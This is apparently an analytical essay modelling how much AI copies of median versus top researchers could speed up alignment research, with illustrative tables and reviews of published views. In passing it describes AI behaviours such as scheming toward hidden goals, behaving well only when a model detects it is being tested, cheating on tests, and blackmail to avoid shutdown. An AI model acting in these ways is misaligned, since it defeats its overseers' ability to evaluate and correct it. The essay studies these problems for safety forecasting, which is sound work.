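The claim that alignment depends on its best people may mean that median researchers contribute much less than top ones, or that they contribute nothing. Under the headcount formula, with a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, a median-to-top ratio of 3.7 means that 14 median researchers match one top researcher. If the ratio for alignment were 30, it would take 900. Even then, a company that could run 900,000 AI copies, each equal to a median researcher, would match a staff of 1,000 top researchers.

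If alignment research requires a minimum level of ability, even 900,000 researchers below that level would make no progress. AI would then give no help with alignment until it reached that level, perhaps long after median-level AI had begun to speed up capabilities research. A company that assumed enough weaker researchers could replace a top one would wrongly believe that its alignment work was keeping pace.

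Weak work could even be worth less than nothing, if it misleads the people who decide whether a system is safe to release.

### How people check the work

The case for a threshold depends largely on how hard alignment research is to check. Weak researchers can make up for poor judgement by trying more things when anyone can see which attempts succeeded, but when only an expert can tell, extra attempts just give the expert more to read.

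The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples in alignment | Record of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests | Clear by construction |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions, mathematics | Finding that training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave more widely | Fairly strong |
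| "Conceptual research" | Thinking and arguing | Describing new ways an AI could go wrong, judging an overall safety plan | Weak |

The categories describe how research is judged, not how much skill it takes to produce. Relativity took an extraordinary conceptual leap, but physicists could test it, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. Some easily checked work may therefore need a genius, and ordinary researchers may be able to do some conceptual work.

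Capabilities research has many clear scores and a lot of normal science. Alignment research also has a lot of normal science, but it has fewer clear scores and, in Carlsmith's view, an important conceptual part. One reader argued in a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* that the difference is more fundamental, because revenue eventually shows whether capabilities work succeeded, while only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment. The reader saw a risk that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment.

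*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), explains why alignment lacks such a test. Researchers need to know whether a powerful AI would do harm if it had the chance, but they cannot safely give it that chance. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply for the real system. A company misled by a capabilities experiment can try again after a training run fails, but a company misled by a safety assessment may release a dangerous system.

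Carlsmith accepts that nobody can run the decisive test, but he thinks experiments may still be able to settle the question. Before handing a friend a knife, a person can be confident that the friend won't stab them, because they have seen how the friend behaves in other situations. The analogy is weaker for an AI that can recognise tests and behave well only during them, and Carlsmith treats that as a crucial problem for researchers to study.

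### Yudkowsky's case for a threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked on alignment for 21 years when he wrote *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He believes that AI safety attracts people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened. He therefore expects that a billion dollars of extra funding would produce mostly noise, which would drown out whatever progress others were making.

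Yudkowsky also rejects the idea of paying proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each to work on alignment. They made their reputations in fields where results quickly show who is right, and he thinks they may do less well without that feedback. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lie, and their funders couldn't tell good work from bad. His test for a core alignment researcher is whether they could have written his list without prompting. As far as he could tell, nobody else had done so.

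If Yudkowsky is right, even the most demanding human benchmark in the forecasts may be too low for alignment research. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) matches the best researcher at an AI company, whose judgement developed in a field with quick feedback. On his view, that person resembles the geniuses he wouldn't hire, and thousands of fast copies would have the same weakness.

He doesn't treat ability as a strict threshold, because he concedes that very talented people in their twenties who are truly interested and have done the reading are more likely than a random person to make core contributions. If ability only changes the chance of success, adding people should make it more likely that someone succeeds. His case against adding people then depends mainly on his claim that the field can't recognise progress, since a thousand extra attempts are no use if nobody notices the one that succeeds.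 He has slightly more hope for large payments made after good work is done, but somebody would still have to identify that work.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, disputes the test in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He regards the list as mostly a collection of earlier points that reflects what Yudkowsky finds important. His centre's report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know describes at least ten difficulties as serious as those on the list, about half of which overlap with it. He adds that society has put very little effort into alignment, so the failures of one small institute are weak evidence of what a larger field could do.

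A defender of the threshold can reply that Christiano is not a median researcher either. His centre's report suggests that more than one group had passed the threshold, but that isn't evidence against a threshold. Christiano also agrees that relatively few researchers work effectively on the problems most relevant to catastrophe, and that some of the highest-level questions will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

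Yudkowsky's evidence is weak. People had many reasons not to write such a list, including other work, and good researchers could be scarce even if a large number of weaker ones could replace each of them.

### Who counts as a top alignment researcher?

Carlsmith's benchmark is AI that does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. He also asks who decides which experts are at the top. He quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano without settling it, even though both men were honest. Forecasters who disagree about which of the two is the best alignment researcher would judge quite different AI systems to meet the benchmark.

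The size of a field also affects the gap between its median and top researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from when OpenAI had about 400 staff, estimated that there were 300 machine learning researchers for every one working on the safety of advanced AI. With at least 100,000 people in machine learning, that implies roughly 330 in safety. The best of 330 people is about 2.7 SDs above the median, and the best of 100,000 is about 4.3 SDs above. If each SD multiplied taste by 1.53 in both fields, the median-to-top ratio would be 3.2 in alignment and 6.1 in machine learning. A survey could therefore find a smaller gap in alignment simply because fewer people had tried it. Alignment has grown since, but the effect remains as long as the field is much smaller than the rest of AI research.

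Experiments with automated researchers have the same problem. The 28 human participants in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) each had at least a year of technical safety experience and had written a paper on the relevant kind of failure, but the paper acknowledges that they may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

### The person who hands over the work

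In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the shortage of talent is among the people who delegate the research. He starts from a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some drawn in green ink. No expert, however good, can do this, and the client doesn't understand why. Wentworth argues that a company that hands alignment to AI would be in the client's position.

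He argues that people who don't understand a subject can't reliably tell real experts from confident impostors, so they will train or prompt the wrong kind of AI. He adds that they won't notice they have failed, so they can't improve by trial and error. In one of his examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss concludes that the model isn't lying and trusts its answer, although the answer doesn't depend on whether the plan is good.

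If human understanding is the bottleneck, moving from median AI researchers to top ones helps alignment research less than it would capabilities research, because the human client can't make full use of the better researchers. Wentworth expects a client with somewhat more understanding to do somewhat better, which implies that one could estimate how much extra understanding among the people in charge improves results. He recommends that people learn more about aligning AI much smarter than themselves, rather than about techniques that work only on present systems.

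A reviewer of the essay objected that checking an idea is easier than coming up with one. Otherwise, the reviewer wrote, open debate would never work, and anyone who solved alignment would be unable to convince others. Christiano likewise argues against Yudkowsky that checking is much easier in virtually every domain of practical research.

Evaluating alignment research may still be too hard for some judges, however, even if it is easier than producing it. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided the job into small parts and listened to AI systems debate it. If he is right, judges need a minimum level of ability, however many of them there are. This is less of a worry when human alignment experts judge AI of about their own ability, which is the case Carlsmith has in mind. Yet the safety researchers who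 scored proposals for the TASTE benchmark at first agreed only 53 per cent of the time. They were judging plans, and would probably have agreed more often about finished experiments.

### The case that much of the work is ordinary research

Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is much more hopeful about what large numbers of researchers can do. In *Alignment is not solved*, which covers models up to late 2025, he lists areas where researchers can already measure progress. In one, an AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving while a third scores the result. In another, weaker models supervise stronger ones, and Anthropic's Claude agents later reached 97 per cent on this task. In other areas, he thinks, people could write a scoring guide and refine it until AI researchers can't easily exploit it.

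He also cites the success of simple methods. After Anthropic added training examples against behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, such behaviour fell to essentially zero in its tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One researcher did most of that work, so it didn't need a large staff. This doesn't show whether a median researcher could have done it.

Leike wants to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as his own team, and more trustworthy. Specialists can still read and understand the work of such a system, and if people can work out how to align superintelligence, so can an AI of their ability. He expects engineering help alone to let his team get much more done, because decisions that need taste take up a very small fraction of its time.

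The time spent on a task is a poor measure of its importance, as Owen's interviews showed for AI research in general. Leike's essay provides weak evidence that this holds for alignment too. In an informal poll around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools, which means they valued the tools about as much as 11 to 33 per cent more people. That seems low given that Claude was already writing almost all the research code, and it suggests that coding wasn't the main constraint. However, managers may have had other reasons to value their staff, and the tools have improved since.

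Christiano expects AI to learn small tasks that give quick feedback and then to combine them in large collaborative projects. He thinks AI that proposes ideas, finds faults in them and suggests changes will help alignment a little well before AI can double the pace of AI research, and a great deal by the time it can. He originally made a stronger claim, that AI's speed and low cost could make human contributions to alignment obsolete while AI was still worse than people in many ways. He withdrew it when a reader objected, but still thought AI's contribution could be large compared with the human one. In his revised view, running AI fast and in many copies can make up for much of its lower quality, but not all.

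Dividing work into small tasks can make it less efficient. Carlsmith mentions a 2020 experiment by the research group Ought in which splitting up programming tasks was less efficient than giving each whole task to one person.

The argument from compute is more promising. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments. If so, labour should carry more weight in alignment than the 0.55 that Redwood Research gives it in AI research as a whole. Raising it to 0.8, purely as an illustration, sharply reduces the number of median researchers needed to match one top researcher with 3.7 times their taste:

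| Weight on labour | Parallelisation exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 30 | 116 | 2,800 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 26 | 233 |

Taste may also matter less when experiments use little compute, because a bad choice wastes less of it. But Carlsmith, who credits Ryan Greenblatt for discussion of the point, warns that this advantage could disappear if the early, compute-intensive stage of training turned out to produce deceptive models. Researchers would then have to experiment on that stage, and their need for compute would rise quickly.

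Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Greenblatt as saying that the risk from misaligned AI seems "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks it could fall to 7 per cent with political will for international coordination and large investment in safety. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold that only a handful of people pass. But his estimate includes political action as well as research, so it doesn't show how many median researchers would match a top one. His thought experiment with Lifland about three companies concerned AI research in general.

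### When more work makes things worse

Leike suggests that AI researchers could make up for poor taste by trying many things, including some that a better researcher would have dismissed. People could then filter the findings and have the AI repeat the most interesting ones. Whether this works depends on how accurate the filter is. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 ideas are sound, and that a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of sound ideas and 10 per cent of unsound ones. The reviewer would accept 9 sound ideas and 99 unsound ones, so only 8 per cent of the accepted ideas would be sound. Ten times as many median researchers would multiply both numbers by ten and leave that share unchanged.

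Repeated checks help a great deal if their mistakes are independent. If an idea has to pass three such checks, about 7 sound ideas and 1 unsound one survive, so 88 per cent of the accepted ideas are sound. If all three checks make the same mistakes, the share is still 8 per cent. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would make the same ones.

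Bowkis and colleagues extend the problem from single findings to the overall judgement of whether an AI is safe. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 1,000. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they could provide no more evidence than one paper, and the chance would still be one in three. A larger workforce produces more papers and makes such connections between them harder to find.

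They expect people to miss more errors in research done by AI than in research done by humans. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those reviewers don't notice. AI can also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as giving a test a file name from which the model can tell it is being tested for scheming.

None of this shows that top researchers would do much better. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on the hardest questions. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in an ether that carried light, and experiments and a new theory eventually changed their minds. If the best alignment researchers share the errors of the median ones, alignment is harder than capabilities research but does not depend more on talent, and an AI as good as the best person would still mislead us.

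The capabilities ratios therefore apply best to alignment work with a trustworthy score, where cheap experiments may even make additional researchers more useful. They apply fairly well to experimental work, where specialists can argue over results and run another test. For conceptual work, the ratio is unknown but probably higher, and there may also be a skill threshold, especially for the people who judge the work.

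Carlsmith hopes to use the easier work to improve how people judge the harder kind. AI researchers could run many experiments on methods of checking. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find errors they had missed. If the methods worked, judges with less expertise could evaluate conceptual research, and median copies would be more useful. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he still holds that alignment may need a lot of research that nobody can easily test.

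Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can handle tasks that are hard to judge, because splitting a hard question into parts leaves some parts that still need expert judgement, and no current method combines connected pieces of evidence well. Leike reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on such tasks without much progress. Their best guess was that the tasks they had reliable answers for didn't benefit from more reasoning, so the experiments couldn't show much about the tasks that do.

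## How much does the benchmark change a projected alignment speedup?

Suppose a team of alignment researchers would need 30 years to finish a research programme, and the company gives the team 100 AI researchers for each of its members. The AI researchers work at human speed, have all the chips they need and can do every part of the job. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the ratios and exponents, which come from the forecasts.

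With a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, 100 times the headcount gives ten times the output, so copies of a median researcher would finish the programme in three years. If the copies instead match the best researcher, and a staff of such people produces 3.7 times as much as a median staff of the same size, output is 37 times as high and the programme takes about ten months.

| Parallelisation exponent | Median-level copies | Top-level copies |
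|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 times as fast, 14 months | 93 times as fast, 4 months |
| 0.5 | 10 times as fast, 3 years | 37 times as fast, 10 months |
| 0.3 | 4 times as fast, 7.5 years | 15 times as fast, 2 years |

The choice of benchmark changes the projected speedup by a factor of 3.7 in every row. But median copies at an exponent of 0.7 finish sooner than top copies at 0.3, so you can't tell from a projected speedup which human the forecaster had in mind. A speedup of 15 could mean top researchers who get in one another's way, or median researchers with an exponent just under 0.6.

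The 30-year figure also depends on a benchmark. The table assumes a median human team, but a real team includes some of the best people in the field. Under the halfway assumption from *AI 2027*, such a team is 1.9 times as productive as a median one. Replacing it with median copies would speed the programme up only 5.2 times, to almost six years, while top copies would speed it up 19 times. A sensible company would keep its best people alongside the median copies, which would raise the speedup above 5.2 times.

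### When to apply the quality ratio

A forecaster could instead count each top copy as 3.7 median workers before applying the exponent. That gives 370 times the headcount and a speedup of 370^0.5, or about 19. The programme then takes 19 months instead of ten, with the same number of copies, ratio and exponent. The speedup is about half as large because extra quality now has the same diminishing returns as extra workers.

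The right order for applying the ratio and the exponent depends on whether the ratio compares companies or individuals. The *AI 2027* survey asked about whole companies, so its answers already describe what a better staff produces together. Applying the exponent to them would discount quality for crowding that the respondents had already considered. If the ratio compares individuals, as when a manager says that one engineer finishes 3.7 times as many tasks as another, there is a better case for applying the ratio before the exponent, because some of the extra work will duplicate what colleagues do. But one excellent engineer needs less coordination than 3.7 ordinary ones, so the true figure probably lies between 19 and 37.

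Counting in median workers can still give the right answer if top copies are converted into median workers at the right rate. At an exponent of 0.5, a whole-staff ratio of 3.7 makes each top copy worth about 14 median workers, not 3.7. The company then has the equivalent of about 1,400 times its headcount, and the square root of that is 37 again. Multiplying the headcount by 3.7 before applying the exponent causes a larger error at lower exponents. At 0.3, it gives a speedup of 5.9 instead of 15, and the programme takes five years instead of two.

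### A strong engineer with weak judgement

Compared with humans, present AI systems are better at some skills than others, so a more realistic example gives the copies uneven skills. Suppose each copy is twice as productive an engineer as the median researcher, but its research taste is one SD below the median, or 0.65 times the median. The engineering figure is close to the factor of 1.9 that the *AI 2027* survey implies for everything except taste. People choose the directions and interpret the results, and the copies do the rest 20 times as fast as the human team would have.

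If the human part took a tenth of the original 30 years, it still takes three years. The other 27 years of work shrink to about 16 months, for a total of 4.4 years. Doubling the copies' engineering skill again would save only eight months, while halving the time people need for their part would save a year and a half.

| Share of the work that people keep | Total time |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 years |
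| 10% | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 7.2 years |

The company could finish sooner by letting the AI choose the directions as well. With 0.65 times the median taste, the copies would make the programme 13 times as fast, finishing it in 2.3 years. Keeping people in charge would be faster only if their part took less than about 3 per cent of the original time.

This calculation assumes that poor taste only slows research down, but a weak judge may also accept a wrong result, and the programme would then end early with a false answer.

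On tasks with a score, human direction may add little. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, groups of AI agents trained undesirable behaviour, such as deception, out of small models. Thirty runs started from an experienced safety researcher's idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own starting point. The human ideas did not improve the results. People had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, though, and all the agents read the same survey of earlier research. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about projects where someone first has to decide what to measure.

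Tasks that AI cannot do at all cap every figure in this example. If those tasks took a tenth of the original 30 years, the programme could be at most ten times as fast, however many copies worked on it and however good they were.

### When the speedup is nil

If the research demands a minimum ability that median researchers lack, as some argue alignment does, median copies give no speedup at any exponent and the programme still takes 30 years. Top copies that meet the minimum would finish in ten months, so the benchmark changes the answer by a factor of 37 instead of 3.7. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith describes a similar danger, in which fast, high-quality AI labour accelerates capabilities research but nobody can use it for safety.

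A forecaster who is unsure about the threshold should not average the speedups. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that median copies fall below the minimum and give no speedup, and a 70 per cent chance that they make the work ten times as fast. The average speedup is 7.3, which would cut the 30-year programme to about four years. But the average time is 11 years, because the programme takes the full 30 years if the copies give no speedup. Neither average is a likely outcome, since the programme takes either three years or 30.

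### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from median copies at an exponent of 0.5, which make the programme ten times as fast, and changes one input at a time. The last row starts from top copies instead, because the order of conversion doesn't affect the result for median copies.

| Input | Range | Speedup | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum ability | Copies fall short, or meet it | 1 to 10 | 10 |
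| Form of the extra labour | 100 times the headcount, or 100 times the speed | 10 to 100 | 10 |
| Parallelisation exponent | 0.3 to 0.7 | 4 to 25 | 6.3 |
| Human benchmark | Median to top | 10 to 37 | 3.7 |
| Amount of AI labour | 30 to 300 times the headcount | 5.5 to 17 | 3.2 |
| Weight on labour | 0.55 to 1 | 3.5 to 10 | 2.8 |
| Work that people keep | 20% to none | 3.6 to 10 | 2.8 |
| Order of conversion | Ratio before or after the exponent | 19 to 37 | 1.9 |

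The human benchmark has the fourth-largest effect on the projected speedup, behind the minimum ability, the form of the labour and the exponent. Its rank depends partly on how much more top researchers are worth than median ones. It falls to seventh if they are worth twice as much and ties for first if they are worth ten times as much.

The value of 100 for speed is an upper limit, because experiments don't run faster when researchers work faster. With Redwood Research's weight of 0.55 on labour, a hundredfold increase in speed makes research about 13 times as fast. Speed still helps much more than headcount, which makes research 3.5 times as fast on the same assumption.

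The exponent matters more as the workforce grows. With ten times the headcount, raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies the speedup by 2.5, which is less than the effect of the benchmark. The two effects are equal at about 26 times the headcount. At 10,000 times the headcount, roughly the scale in forecasts of fully automated research, the same change in exponent multiplies the speedup by 40.

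### Alignment compared with capabilities research

A faster alignment programme helps less if capabilities research speeds up just as much. Suppose both fields get 100 times their headcount, with the same exponent and median-to-top ratio. Median copies make both fields ten times as fast, and top copies make them 37 times as fast. The 3.7-fold difference between the benchmarks cancels, and the speed of alignment research relative to capabilities research stays the same.

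The benchmark still changes how long a company would have to wait. Suppose capabilities research is 15 human-paced years from a system that would be too dangerous to build before the 30-year alignment programme is complete. With median copies, the company could build the system after 18 months but would have to wait another 18 for the alignment work. With top copies, the wait would be about five months.

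*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of a plan for a responsible company whose competitors will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. Such a company might manage to wait five months, but not 18. By default, the plan is to pause only once AI can automate both AI research and ongoing safety work, on the reasoning that slowing down later gives a larger safety speedup. In the 30-year example, a six-month pause gives five years' worth of alignment work with median copies and 18 years' worth with top ones. Under the plan, the company takes on more risk before the later pause, and the more capable AI may be harder to align, so the programme might need more than 30 years' worth of work.

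An AI could match the best capabilities researchers, who have clear scores to learn from, while its judgement in alignment is still that of a median researcher. Capabilities research would then go 37 times as fast and alignment research ten times as fast, and the company would have to wait more than two and a half years. To speed up both fields equally, the company would need about 14 times as many AI copies per human researcher on alignment as on capabilities.

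The balance also shifts if the median-to-top ratio is larger in alignment, even when AI is at the same human level in both fields. Suppose the ratio is 3.7 in capabilities research and 10 in alignment, and each field's present staff is halfway between all-median and all-top, as in the halfway assumption:

| Level of the copies in both fields | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
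| Median | 5.2 times as fast | 3.2 times as fast |
| Top | 19 times as fast | 32 times as fast |

If alignment depends more on its best people, it lags by a factor of 1.6 while AI is at the median level and gains by the same factor once AI reaches the top. People who expect alignment to depend on exceptional talent therefore have reason to worry most about the period when AI can replace ordinary researchers but not the best ones. If that period lasts a year, alignment falls behind by another two years of human-paced progress, which top copies in both fields would make up in about two months. That recovery comes too late if someone builds a dangerous system first, and it never comes if AI's taste in alignment stays at the median.

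Differences in compute favour alignment, because the running time of experiments probably holds alignment research back less than capabilities research. Most of Forethought's interviewees named running time as the main constraint on capabilities research. Labour therefore probably has more weight in alignment. With a weight of 0.55 for capabilities and an illustrative 0.8 for alignment, median copies make capabilities research 3.5 times as fast and alignment research 6.3 times as fast.

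A shared median-to-top ratio still cancels in this case if taste multiplies each field's whole output. If better researchers only count as more labour, quality has more effect in the field where labour has more weight. Top copies would then make capabilities research 7.3 times as fast and alignment research 18 times as fast, and alignment's advantage would grow from 1.8 to 2.5 times. The advantage could also shrink if companies with vast amounts of AI labour move towards capabilities research that needs less compute, as Lifland expects in his notes on the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model.

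### What published projections assume

Few people have published a number for how much AI will speed up alignment research, and those who have usually don't say how good the AI researchers would be compared with human ones.

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, by a researcher who works on breaking neural networks into understandable parts, predicts a speedup of 3 to 5 times. The prediction assumes that AI models stop improving and people spend 6 to 12 months building better tools around them. The baseline is the researcher's own team a year earlier, not a median or top researcher. Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times because the team had moved from toy models to real ones, which took longer to train and gave less clear results.

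The original estimate would shorten the 30-year programme to 6 to 10 years, and the revised one to 15 to 20. Changing the kind of work lengthened the forecast by a factor of 2 to 2.5, with the same AI and people. The team's existing tools also matter. A commenter who had already built a fast research setup agreed that researchers waste a great deal of effort, but doubted that agents could easily take over the wasted part.

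Other projections use a threefold speedup as a marker. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* gives a speedup of more than three times as an example of a significant AI contribution to alignment. It predicts that AI will become useful for alignment at about the same time as it gets better at capabilities research, but it doesn't specify a human benchmark. The AI 2040 roadmap sets its first threshold at a threefold acceleration of labour in AI research and predicts that AI will be very useful for safety work from about that point, but it gives no figure for the speedup in safety work.

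With a weight of 0.55, a threefold labour speedup makes research 1.8 times as fast, and the 30-year programme would take 16 years. With a weight of 0.8, research is 2.4 times as fast, and the programme would take 12 years. The roadmap's later threshold depends on which tasks AI can do. If safety work requires conceptual research that is hard to check, and AI is comparatively bad at it, capabilities research may already have sped up enormously by the time AI can do that work.

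The best-known probabilities for a threefold acceleration concern capabilities alone. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. When asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts raised their median only to 20.5 per cent, while the superforecasters raised theirs to 18 per cent. "Human researchers" could mean ordinary or exceptional ones, and the condition is much harder to meet if it means exceptional ones.

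The experiment on training out undesirable behaviour gives a rough measurement for alignment. Its human benchmark is a group of safety researchers with 2.5 years' experience on average, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, so AI was at most 1.25 times as fast in elapsed time. The difference in cost was much larger. The agents worked in groups of five, and each used about $4 of computation an hour, so 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, not counting the chips for training. Eight hours of one person's time at $150 an hour cost $1,200, about nine times as much.

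Neither number is a reliable estimate of the speedup. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the AI's result is the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. For the four kinds of failure where a valid human idea had any positive effect, the agents needed 8.6 hours to overtake it. They might also have needed longer to beat a stronger group of people.

Some forecasts don't project an alignment speedup. *AI 2027* has no quantitative model of alignment progress to match its takeoff forecast. Lifland told AXRP that he had since worked on a very simple one. In that model, the chance of success depends on how well a company's leaders make decisions and on how much compute the company uses for alignment, relative to what capabilities research would use at full speed. The model has no human benchmark. Lifland thinks the harder problem is working out which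 goals a given kind of training would produce.

Bowkis and colleagues model alignment as a chain in which each generation of AI, together with human researchers, works out how to align the next. People hand over a growing share of the research as the AI improves. The approach works only if the first AI is not scheming and the gap in ability between generations stays small. An AI as good as the best human researcher could still fail to align a far more capable successor, and a weaker AI could succeed if the gap were small enough.

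The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* relies more on time than on speed. One of its developers commented that its main proposal gives many people years of access to roughly human-level AI, which they would hopefully use to make progress. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, more open development.

With ten years, the choice between median and top researchers matters much less. Every combination in the first table finishes the 30-year programme in that time, including median copies at an exponent of 0.3. With only one year, median copies don't finish at any of the three exponents, and top copies finish only at 0.5 or above. But if median copies fall below a minimum ability, the company completes at most a third of the programme in ten years.
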